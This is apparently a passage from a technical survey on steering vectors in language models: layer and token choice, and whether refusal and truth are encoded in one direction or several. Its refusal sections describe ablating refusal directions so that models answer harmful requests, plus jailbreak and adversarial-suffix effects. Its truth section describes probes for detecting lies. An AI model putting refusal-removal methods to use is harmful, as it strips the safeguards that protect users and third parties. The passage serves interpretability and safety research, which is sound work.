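The best layer for steering varies a lot between concepts. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, the best layers ranged from 28 to 49 in Gemma 3 27B and from 5 to 45 in Llama 3.3 70B. For a professional tone, the best layer was 49 in Gemma and 5 in Llama. Some of this variation may be noise, because many layers work about equally well for some concepts.

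Agreement between difference vectors also rises and falls with depth, in a different pattern for each concept. Since agreement sets a minimum for the first component's share, the same pairs can look one-dimensional at a layer with high agreement and have a much flatter spectrum at other layers. Layers with high agreement at the last prompt token also tended to be good for steering. A search of only the 15 layers with the highest agreement took 8.2 trials on average to get within 5% of the best score found, compared with 13.7 for a search of every layer. Limiting the search this way noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

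Hundia and colleagues chose layers by how well the mean difference separates the two groups of activations. They projected each activation onto the mean difference and calculated

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. They tested five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and considered 22 layers in each. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Choosing the best of the top three layers raised this to 97%.

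The method was less reliable for hallucination. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at the chosen layers gave 72% or 76% accuracy, compared with 96% at the best layer. With 50 test questions per behaviour, each accuracy has a standard error of several percentage points, but this gap is too large to dismiss as noise. Because d′ measures separation along only one direction, it can't be used to determine how many dimensions a concept has at the chosen layer.

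Choosing the best layer separately for each number of dimensions k can distort a comparison between values of k. In this invented example, each entry is the share of responses that steering changes successfully.

| Layer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best layer for each k | 80% | 85% | 85% |

The curve levels off at two dimensions in layer 12 and at one in layer 20. The bottom row describes neither layer correctly, because it makes it look as if one dimension is almost enough and a second adds a little.

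Random error can also create a false gain, as it does when a researcher tunes more coefficients for a larger subspace. If more layers work at k = 5 than at k = 1, chance is likely to inflate the highest score more at k = 5. Scoring the chosen layers on new prompts removes this error, but it doesn't solve the problem in the table. To solve that, a researcher has to choose the layers before varying k and report a full curve for each layer.

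### Token position

An activation can reflect only the tokens up to its own position. Chat models use a template that wraps each request in fixed markers, which end the user's turn and begin the model's.

| Position | What the model has processed |
|---|---|
| Last token of the user's request | the whole request, but not the markers that follow it |
| Last template token | the request and the signal to start answering |
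| Last response token | the request and the complete response |
| Response average | each part of the response, as the model wrote or read it |

The last prompt token is usually the last template token, which is the same in every prompt, so the token itself cancels from the difference vectors. The last token of the request may be "bomb" in one prompt and "cake" in another, which adds variation that has little to do with a general concept. If a pair consists of opposed responses to the same question, the difference is exactly zero at both positions, because the two texts are identical until the response begins.

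Averaging activations over a response smooths out differences between individual tokens, but it can dilute a concept that only a few tokens express. If only 10 tokens in a 200-token answer express the concept, averaging reduces the shift to a twentieth of its size. Averaging can also lower the estimated dimensionality. Suppose a concept shifts activations along one direction early in a response and along a perpendicular direction later. Averaging each response gives one vector halfway between the two, so the estimate is one dimension. Treating early and late tokens as separate rows of the contrast matrix gives an estimate of two.

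Braun and colleagues found that the vectors from their seven prompt designs differed partly because of token position. In some designs they recorded the activation just before the model gave its answer, and in others at an answer already filled in. Vectors from different positions tended to be less similar, which they attribute to the model using different computations to choose an answer than to continue after one.

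In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, averaging activations over the response gave better steering vectors than using the last prompt token, but the last prompt token better predicted which layers would work. Agreement scores at the two positions often varied differently across layers, with a correlation below 0.2 in 21 of the 60 model-concept combinations. For the "golden gate" concept in Gemma 2 2B, steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, but the last prompt token pointed to earlier layers. A dimension count at the most promising layer for one position may therefore not hold at the other.

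### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

A difference of a few tokens can change which concept a researcher measures. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last template token, where researchers usually look for refusal, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Three models refused harmful requests less often when the template tokens after the request were missing. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that the models form part of the decision to refuse while processing those tokens.

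Most harmful requests get refused and most harmless ones get answered, so ordinary prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected exceptions, both harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. The refused harmless requests came from a dataset of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to "strangle" financial options. For each layer and token position, they calculated the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to.

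| Exception | Closer to, at the last request token | Closer to, at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

Activations mostly grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. The grouping by refusal at the second position began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens just before and between the two positions. The last token of the request was the only one where both exceptions grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

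They then calculated a difference in means at each position, calling the first the harmfulness direction and the second the refusal direction. Both came largely from the same prompts, but their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was about 0.1. This alone doesn't show that the two directions represent different concepts, because a model could represent one concept along different directions at different tokens.

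Steering with either direction could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused 94% of them when steered with the harmfulness direction at layer 9, where that direction worked best, and 100% when steered with the refusal direction at layer 11. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. By this test, the two directions might seem to be two dimensions of refusal.

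To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it had to use a word of agreement to call a request harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

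This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, though the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to all input tokens because it had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. They also had to adapt the question's wording to each model. The refusal direction may partly make words like "No" more likely, which would fit their view that it represents surface-level refusal more than a judgement about the request.

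Other results suggest that harmfulness and refusal can change separately. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) moved activations away from refusal but left many of them on the harmful side at the last token of the request. Rewriting a request with persuasive arguments sometimes moved its activations to the harmless side too. Fine-tuning the models to comply with harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness measure.

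The two positions would probably also give different dimension counts. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for several categories of harm. The harmfulness directions for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the refusal directions had an average of 0.89. If the unit vectors for ten categories all had pairwise cosines of 0.6, their participation ratio would be about 2.4. With cosines of 0.89, it would be about 1.2.

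Steering gave some support for separate kinds of harmfulness, but not for one dimension per category. For requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's own direction changed the model's judgement in 100% of cases, but so did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed it in 32% of cases, and the average over all categories was 52%. These figures use each direction's best layer, so they may exaggerate how well some directions work.

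Narrow training data also limited how far the harmfulness measure generalised, because the original prompts captured only part of what counts as harmful. The measure detected 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. But on a different moderation dataset, it detected only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from each category raised this to between 83% and 95%.

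If a researcher pools difference vectors from the two positions, harmfulness and refusal can look like a single two-dimensional refusal concept. For example, stacking equal numbers of difference vectors of the same length along two directions with a cosine of 0.1 gives eigenvalue shares of 55% and 45%, and a participation ratio of 1.98. Averaging the two positions instead gives a single direction about 42 degrees from each of the original two. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may mix the two concepts differently.

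### A worked plan for one concept

A researcher could test whether the estimated number of dimensions for refusal is stable by crossing two pair designs, three layers and two token positions, which gives twelve combinations. In the first design, both prompts contain the same harmless request, but one adds an instruction to refuse and the other adds an instruction to help. The second design makes a small edit that turns a harmless request into a harmful one, such as changing "How do I wipe my laptop?" to "How do I wipe my neighbour's laptop?". In both designs, the researcher keeps only pairs in which the model refuses one prompt and answers the other.

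Each design could use 400 pairs spread over 20 templates, with ten templates for estimating the subspace and ten for testing it. A random split of the pairs would put near-copies in both halves. In a model with 32 layers, the researcher might choose layers 10, 16 and 22 in advance. At each layer, they would record the activation at the last template token and the average activation over the first 30 response tokens. Using the same number of tokens for every response prevents short refusals from introducing a difference in length.

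The researcher would then take these steps for each combination:

1. Compute the centred and uncentred spectra, and compare them with spectra from null pairs. For the first design, these could be two wordings of the same instruction. For the second, they could be edits that leave the request harmless, such as changing "laptop" to "tablet".
2. Check whether each pair's position along the leading components correlates with changes in length, sentiment or topic, as Sood recommends.
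3. Measure how much of the squared length of the test templates' difference vectors falls inside the subspace, then repeat this with test vectors from the other design, layers and position. Use random subspaces of the same dimension as a baseline.
4. Add and ablate the first one, two, three and five directions at the same layer. Choose any coefficients on separate prompts, and test the result on prompts from both designs.

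| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both designs give the same count, and each subspace captures the other design's test vectors well | a stable dimension at that layer and position |
| The null pairs give the same count | ordinary variation between texts |
| The count is one with a few templates, rises as templates are added, then levels off | the first templates were too similar |
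| The count keeps rising, and the new components follow length or topic | uncontrolled variety |
| The designs share one component, but each has others that don't transfer | one shared direction, plus effects of each design |
| Each position gives one dimension, but pooling them gives two | different concepts, or one concept represented differently at each position |
| Only the layer with the best score gives a low count | a result specific to that layer, or a selection effect |

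If harmfulness and refusal are separate, the two designs should not match completely, because the first changes only refusal, using harmless requests, while the second changes both refusal and harmfulness. If the designs share one component at the last template token and the second has another, the extra component may represent harmfulness. The researcher could then use the added question from Zhao and colleagues to test whether that component changes the model's judgement of the request.

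Agreement between the designs could still come from a shared confound. Refusals often start with the same few words, so a component that appears in every response average might represent an apology. Restricting the comparison to refusals with varied openings would test this. Sood's proposal also allows that a given model may have no clean subspace for a given concept. If the count changes with every design and the subspaces don't transfer, the researcher should report that result instead of choosing one of the twelve numbers.

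## Refusal: one direction or several

Researchers have tested the single-direction idea most directly on refusal. They have found one direction that controls it, many directions that do, and kinds of refusal that none of their directions controlled. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers tested different kinds of refusal and used different standards for control.

### One direction in 13 models

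The debate began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and at every template token after the request. They then tested these candidate directions on separate prompts and kept the one that best caused refusals when added and prevented them when ablated, while otherwise changing the model little.

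The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the chosen direction lowered refusal rates, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The ablation was also fairly selective. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and maths stayed within the margin of error for all but two models. But scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that some of its questions come close to topics that models refuse.

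In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", Arditi et al. describe one direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Ablation shows that the tested models can't refuse normally without it, but ablating other directions could have the same effect, and they didn't search for any. They call the work an existence proof. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger, which their prompts could not separate.

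Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 2 still refused many harmful requests after the ablation when it was given its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 22.6% with the guidelines and 79.9% without them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The Qwen models, whose system prompt is minimal, showed no such gap. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompt fully explains the difference. Still, written instructions may give a model a way to refuse that doesn't depend on this direction.

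### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it induced refusal when added, suppressed refusal when ablated, and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

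The new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 56.7. Part of the difference in means therefore seems to affect other behaviour without being needed for refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of working directions. They trained N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every direction in the cone

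{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero}

would control refusal. The coefficients can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. In two dimensions, such a cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and reported working cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The directions did not all work equally well, though. The weakest ones got worse as the cones grew, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

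A five-dimensional cone can exist even if refusal depends on one direction, just as all four axes could steer a behaviour that depended only on (½, ½, ½, ½). Suppose the refusal score is the activation's position along

g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5

Each of the five axes has a cosine of 0.45 with g, and every other direction in the cone has a higher one, so adding any direction in the cone raises the score. If a harmful request puts the activation along g, ablating any one of these directions lowers the score by at least 20%. If that drop is enough to stop the refusal, ablation works for every direction in the cone.

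This simple model also reproduces how the real cones got worse. In an N-dimensional cone, the lowest cosine with g is at most 1/√N, which is 0.71 for two dimensions and 0.45 for five. The weakest directions are the axes at the cone's edge, and Wollschläger and colleagues report that the basis vectors of their cones degraded first.

Ablating a single direction is enough to stop refusal. This is evidence against five redundant copies of the refusal signal, because the other four could still trigger a refusal. To show that refusal needs five dimensions, researchers would have to find that it survives the removal of any four and stops only when the fifth is also removed. The cones show instead that many directions are each sufficient, at least for most requests.

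### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can still interact, because each layer computes its update from the whole activation. Ablating one direction early in the model can change what later layers add along another. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be exactly perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction made later activations point less strongly along the other.

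They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They modified the search to penalize such changes and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each suppressed refusal more often than a random direction did, but each new direction was less successful than the one before.

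Their best evidence for several mechanisms comes from ablating these directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional direction suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. So the difference in means apparently misses something that contributes to refusal in this model.

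It is less clear that the directions belong to separate mechanisms, since independent directions can still feed the same decision. Suppose the score is the position along (½, ½, ½, ½) and the activation is (2, 2, 2, 2), which gives a score of 4. Ablating the first coordinate doesn't change the other three, but it lowers the score to 3. Each further ablation lowers it by another 1. The effects add up even though there is only one decision. (The cosines with the remaining axes do change in this tiny example, because the vector gets shorter. In a real activation, where most of the length has nothing to do with refusal, they would barely move.)

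Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated by intervening along the difference in means. They acknowledge that these shared targets could keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

They checked whether inputs can affect one of the independent directions, which matters because an intervention can succeed along a direction the model does not normally use. They optimised text appended to harmful requests both to reduce the direction's presence in the activations and to make the model comply. The model then gave harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. Since they optimised the text for both goals, the change along this direction may not have caused the harmful answers.

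### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as those they can't carry out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to the model as if it were a person. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that didn't.

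In Gemma, cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. They averaged 0.71 among the seven safety directions, 0.64 among the other four and 0.42 between the two groups. The participation ratio of the 11 unit vectors is about 2.4, and their first uncentred component accounts for roughly 60% of the total squared length. So the directions share a large component but are not identical. Part of that component may come from the harmless prompts, which were taken from a common pool for ten of the categories.

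Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of prompts from the same category, the average cosine between the resulting directions was at least 0.95. This somewhat overstates the stability, because the smallest categories had about 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 from them overlapped. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.42 is large. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that in two of three models, a category's refusal plane matched other categories' planes about as well as it matched its own re-estimate.

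The distinct directions had very similar effects on how often the models refused. At the highest strength, steering Gemma with any of the 11 made it refuse at least 92% of prompts, harmful or harmless. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At a lower strength, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47% to 71%.

Even so, the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was much the same. The direction for unanswerable requests made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 71% of harmless ones. The direction for help with crimes, at half the strength, made it refuse 98% and 66%. This is the pattern to expect if all the vectors act on one decision and some point towards it more than others.

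The directions did change the reasons models gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal they classified cited Gemma's nature or abilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of responses said the request was unclear. Most of the safety directions produced mainly moral or legal objections. The pattern was less clear in Llama. One dimension may therefore control whether a model refuses without controlling how it explains the refusal.

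The reasons might follow from the topics of the prompts used to find each direction. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal, then estimated new directions. One of the six rewritings raised refusals based on ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others added between 4 and 7 refusals of the intended kind, which could be chance, and two added none. This is some evidence that the directions encode the reason for refusing, but not enough to support the paper's conclusion that they primarily track it.

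Ablation had less uniform effects than steering. Removing one safety direction from Gemma nearly eliminated refusals in most of the safety categories, but 34% to 45% of refusals remained in the four non-safety categories. The safety direction therefore contributed to more than half of the non-safety refusals, but something else sustained the rest. In a second test with different prompts, removing the most effective direction stopped 97% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 41% of its other refusals.

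The effect of ablating a direction depended heavily on the prompts used to estimate it. In Gemma, two directions estimated from different selections of the same dataset stopped 2% and 76% of refusals. Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. But in their detailed results, the 87%, which is for Qwen, comes from a direction built from a single dataset. Directions built from an even mixture of the categories stopped 35% to 46% of refusals on average. A shared component probably exists, but these averages don't show that mixing categories reliably isolates it.

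The paper's other evidence for a shared core comes from sparse autoencoders. For each category, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features whose activity best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. They report that nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists, but that can't be right, because some pairs of lists shared fewer than 800. The overlap is still large, but it may be inflated. Few features are active at any one token, so the lower part of each list could consist of features that barely distinguish the prompts.

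### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang and colleagues studied a different exception, in which the model refuses because someone has told it to. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with 200 pairs and up to five dimensions, and found that one dimension gave nearly all the available control over refusals triggered by safety training. They then tested whether ablating the safety subspace still worked when the prompt contained an instruction to refuse.

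| Request | Instruction in the prompt | Effect of ablating the safety subspace |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | none | suppressed refusal |
| harmful | refuse harmful requests | suppressed refusal |
| harmful | refuse everything | little suppression |
| harmless | refuse everything | little suppression |

A model must judge whether a request is harmful to follow an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but not to follow an instruction to refuse everything. The pattern would make sense if the safety direction carried that judgement or linked it to refusal, because the model could then still refuse for other reasons after the direction was removed.

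Wang and colleagues also built subspaces specifically for refusal on instruction. Each pair contrasted a refusal with a helpful response to the same harmless question. Even with five dimensions, these subspaces did not control the behaviour reliably. Ablating them didn't suppress refusal in Llama in any of the four conditions, and it made Qwen's responses less coherent.

This doesn't establish that refusal on instruction has more than five dimensions, because the five directions may have been the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues took these activations at the last token of a finished response, but for safety refusals they used the end of the prompt, before the model had responded. The leading directions at the end of a response may reflect the text just written and have little to do with the decision to write it. The two experiments differ in pair design, token position and kind of refusal,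 and any of these could account for the different results.

An instruction also stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every new token. The model may follow it using the same mechanisms it uses for any other instruction. If so, suppressing the refusal would damage abilities the model needs to write a sensible answer, which would fit the incoherence in Qwen. A useful control would be to test whether intervening on the same subspaces also disrupts the model's ability to follow an instruction unrelated to refusal, such as one to answer in French.

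### Whether centring explains the failure on Llama

Of the three methods, only centred PCA failed to control safety refusals in Llama, although it worked in Qwen. Centring may well be the cause, because it removes the mean difference that Arditi and colleagues used. With unmatched pairs like these, it can also leave components that mostly reflect topic.

A result from other models makes this more plausible. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that activations in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS vary very little along the refusal direction. In both models, the variance along it was lower than along at least 90% of the random directions used for comparison. Centred PCA would rank such a direction near the bottom, so the first five components would miss it.

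But centring alone can't explain why PCA worked in Qwen. Refusal may have varied more in strength across Qwen's pairs and so remained after centring, or some of Qwen's centred components may have overlapped with the decision by chance, as many directions seem to do. Wang and colleagues don't report the angles between the mean difference and the centred components, which would help to distinguish these explanations. A more direct test would be to add the mean difference to Llama's centred subspace. If that restored control, centring would be the likely cause of its loss.

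### What safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks and measured how its activations changed. They fitted a linear map, W, from the activations before fine-tuning to those after it. They then applied SVD to W − I, where I is the identity matrix, so that the components describe only the change. This method doesn't require choosing contrast pairs, but it leaves out anything the model represented before fine-tuning.

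With supervised training, the number of components needed to explain a set share of the variance was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the number kept rising through the last layer.

In later layers, the largest component predicted refusal about as well as a probe did. Removing it at one late layer eliminated the model's ability to refuse. Some smaller components at layer 14 responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as hypothetical framing or role-play. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but did not affect its refusals of the others.

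Pan and colleagues conclude that several directions jointly control safety behaviour. Their results are consistent with several features in the middle layers feeding one later decision. Representing those features would take several dimensions, while the decision may take only one. However, most of the evidence comes from a single model. They also describe training data that taught the supervised version to label prompts as safe or unsafe, so its largest component may partly represent that label.

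The wording of training examples may also explain why refusal so often looks one-dimensional. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters and linked its refusal direction to the repetitive openings of the refusals in its training data. If most refusals begin with nearly the same words, training keeps pushing the activations in the same direction. In controlled experiments, more varied openings could raise the stable rank of the activation changes, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Refusals then became harder to remove by ablating a direction.

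### Reconciling the results

The main studies differ in which refusals they covered, what they counted as success, and whether they looked for one working direction or all of them.

| Study | Refusals | Criterion | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful requests | one direction induces and suppresses refusal | sufficiency |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | harmful requests | every direction in a cone does so | sufficiency of many directions, with a partial search for independent ones |
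| Joad and colleagues | 11 categories | similar directions, similar effects | sufficiency by steering, exhaustiveness by ablation across categories |
| Wang and colleagues | harmful requests and instructions to refuse | control stops improving with more dimensions | sufficiency of subspaces from three methods |
| Pan and colleagues | jailbreaks, after extra training | share of the change in activations | size of the change, with ablation of selected components |

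One well-chosen direction is enough to control most of a model's refusal behaviour on ordinary harmful requests, if we consider only whether it refuses. None of these studies shows that such refusals need more than one direction, though the cones show that many different directions work.

One safety direction does not account for every kind of refusal. Intervening on it left many refusals based on ability or missing information in place, and hardly affected refusals the model had been instructed to give. Other kinds remain mostly untested. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B for declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge, but did not check whether it is the same as the safety direction.

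Wrongly refusing harmless requests may be another separate case. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that these refusals needed substantially more principal components than refusals of harmful requests to reach 80% of the variance. The number of components depends on how the activations vary, so the difference may partly reflect a wider range of topics among the harmless requests.

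These distinctions don't resolve every disagreement. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from a second dimension for safety refusals, while Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions together beat the difference-in-means direction. The two studies used different models and chose directions differently. Running both methods on one model would show whether the extra directions still help once the first is as good as possible.

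It is also unclear why the difference in means works well in some studies and badly in others. Arditi and colleagues chose the best of many candidate directions for each model. Joad and colleagues fixed the layer and position for each model, and most of their category directions did almost nothing when ablated from Gemma. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most candidate directions had excessive side effects in many models, especially Qwen2.5. The success of the selected direction is therefore weak evidence of how well a typical difference in means works.

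The hardest conflict to resolve is over what the direction represents. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues compared answered harmless prompts with refused harmful ones and, separately, with refused harmless ones. If both differences mainly reflected refusal, they should be similar, but their average cosine was only about 0.10. This suggests that the usual contrast captures harmfulness more than refusal. However, Zhao and colleagues found that in three other models, activations at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. Refused harmless prompts were scarce in some of the Gemma comparisons, and the two studies did not use exactly the same token position, so the question remains open.

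All the evidence for several dimensions comes from small models. Wollschläger and colleagues went up to 14 billion parameters, Joad and colleagues to 9 billion, and Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues to 8 billion. Only Arditi and colleagues tested models of around 70 billion parameters, and they looked for a single direction. Size could matter, because larger models in the Qwen2.5 family supported larger cones. The larger models might have more ways to refuse, or their wider activation spaces might only have more room for directions that overlap with the same decision.

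## Truth and deception: one direction or several

Early studies of truth, like those of refusal, found a single direction, and later studies found others. Deception is harder to study than either because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true as well as what it outputs.

### A truth direction that failed on "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the final punctuation mark of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." In the two larger models, true and false statements on one topic separated clearly along the top two principal components. Probes also transferred between very different topics. For example, probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

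They then added a truth direction to false statements, subtracted it from true ones, and measured how much the model's true-or-false judgments changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. A direction from text that was likely or unlikely, rather than true or false, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements, so likelihood may account for part of the effect.

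The truth direction sometimes differed between datasets. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" inserted. In earlier layers the two pointed in opposite directions, and in later layers they aligned.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

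μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

| Statement | True or false | Sign along t_G | Sign along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | + | + |
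| Paris is in Japan | false | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | false | − | + |

Both sentences that mention France are positive along t_P, so t_P indicates whether the claim would be true without the "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested a similar feature, which represents a close association between two things, such as a city and its country.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds roughly t_G + t_P, but true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The product of these two directions is

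(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the product is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe gets them backwards, and if t_G is longer, it transfers to them. The sequence Marks and Tegmark saw across layers would therefore follow if t_P were longer in early layers and t_G in later ones.

Bürger and colleagues counted dimensions by centring each dataset's activations, averaging those for true and false statements separately, and running PCA on the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, two components explained over 60%. Their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97, respectively. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no clear third component. The main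 results come from Llama 3 8B, and five other models had a similar two-dimensional subspace.

The count depends on the averaging, which discards variation unrelated to truth. Without it, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance. Some truth-related structure also lay outside these components. After Bürger and colleagues projected out both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it failed on other topics. When they added statements joined by "and" to its training data, the probe could also separate true from false "and" and "or" statements about other topics. They therefore describe the truth subspace as at least two-dimensional.

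One dimension is still enough to read truth, because t_G alone separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. The second dimension, t_P, matters because a probe that mixes it in will fail on new kinds of sentence. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the signs along t_G and t_P are statistically independent, so by the test of Engels and colleagues they look more like two one-dimensional features than one two-dimensional feature.

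Separating the two directions also helped detect lies. In one role-play scenario, an estate agent who needs to sell a house hides that it has termites. A classifier that uses t_G distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 truthful replies with 94% accuracy, while ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. Both were trained only on simple factual statements.

A model may learn a general truth direction because it helps predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed.

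### Truth cones

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues to truth. They asked five models to judge simple statements and allowed only "Yes" or "No" answers. They trained each cone so that adding its directions turned the answer to a false statement into "Yes" and ablating them turned the answer to a true statement into "No". The table shows the percentage of answers that switched, averaged over random directions from each cone.

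| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

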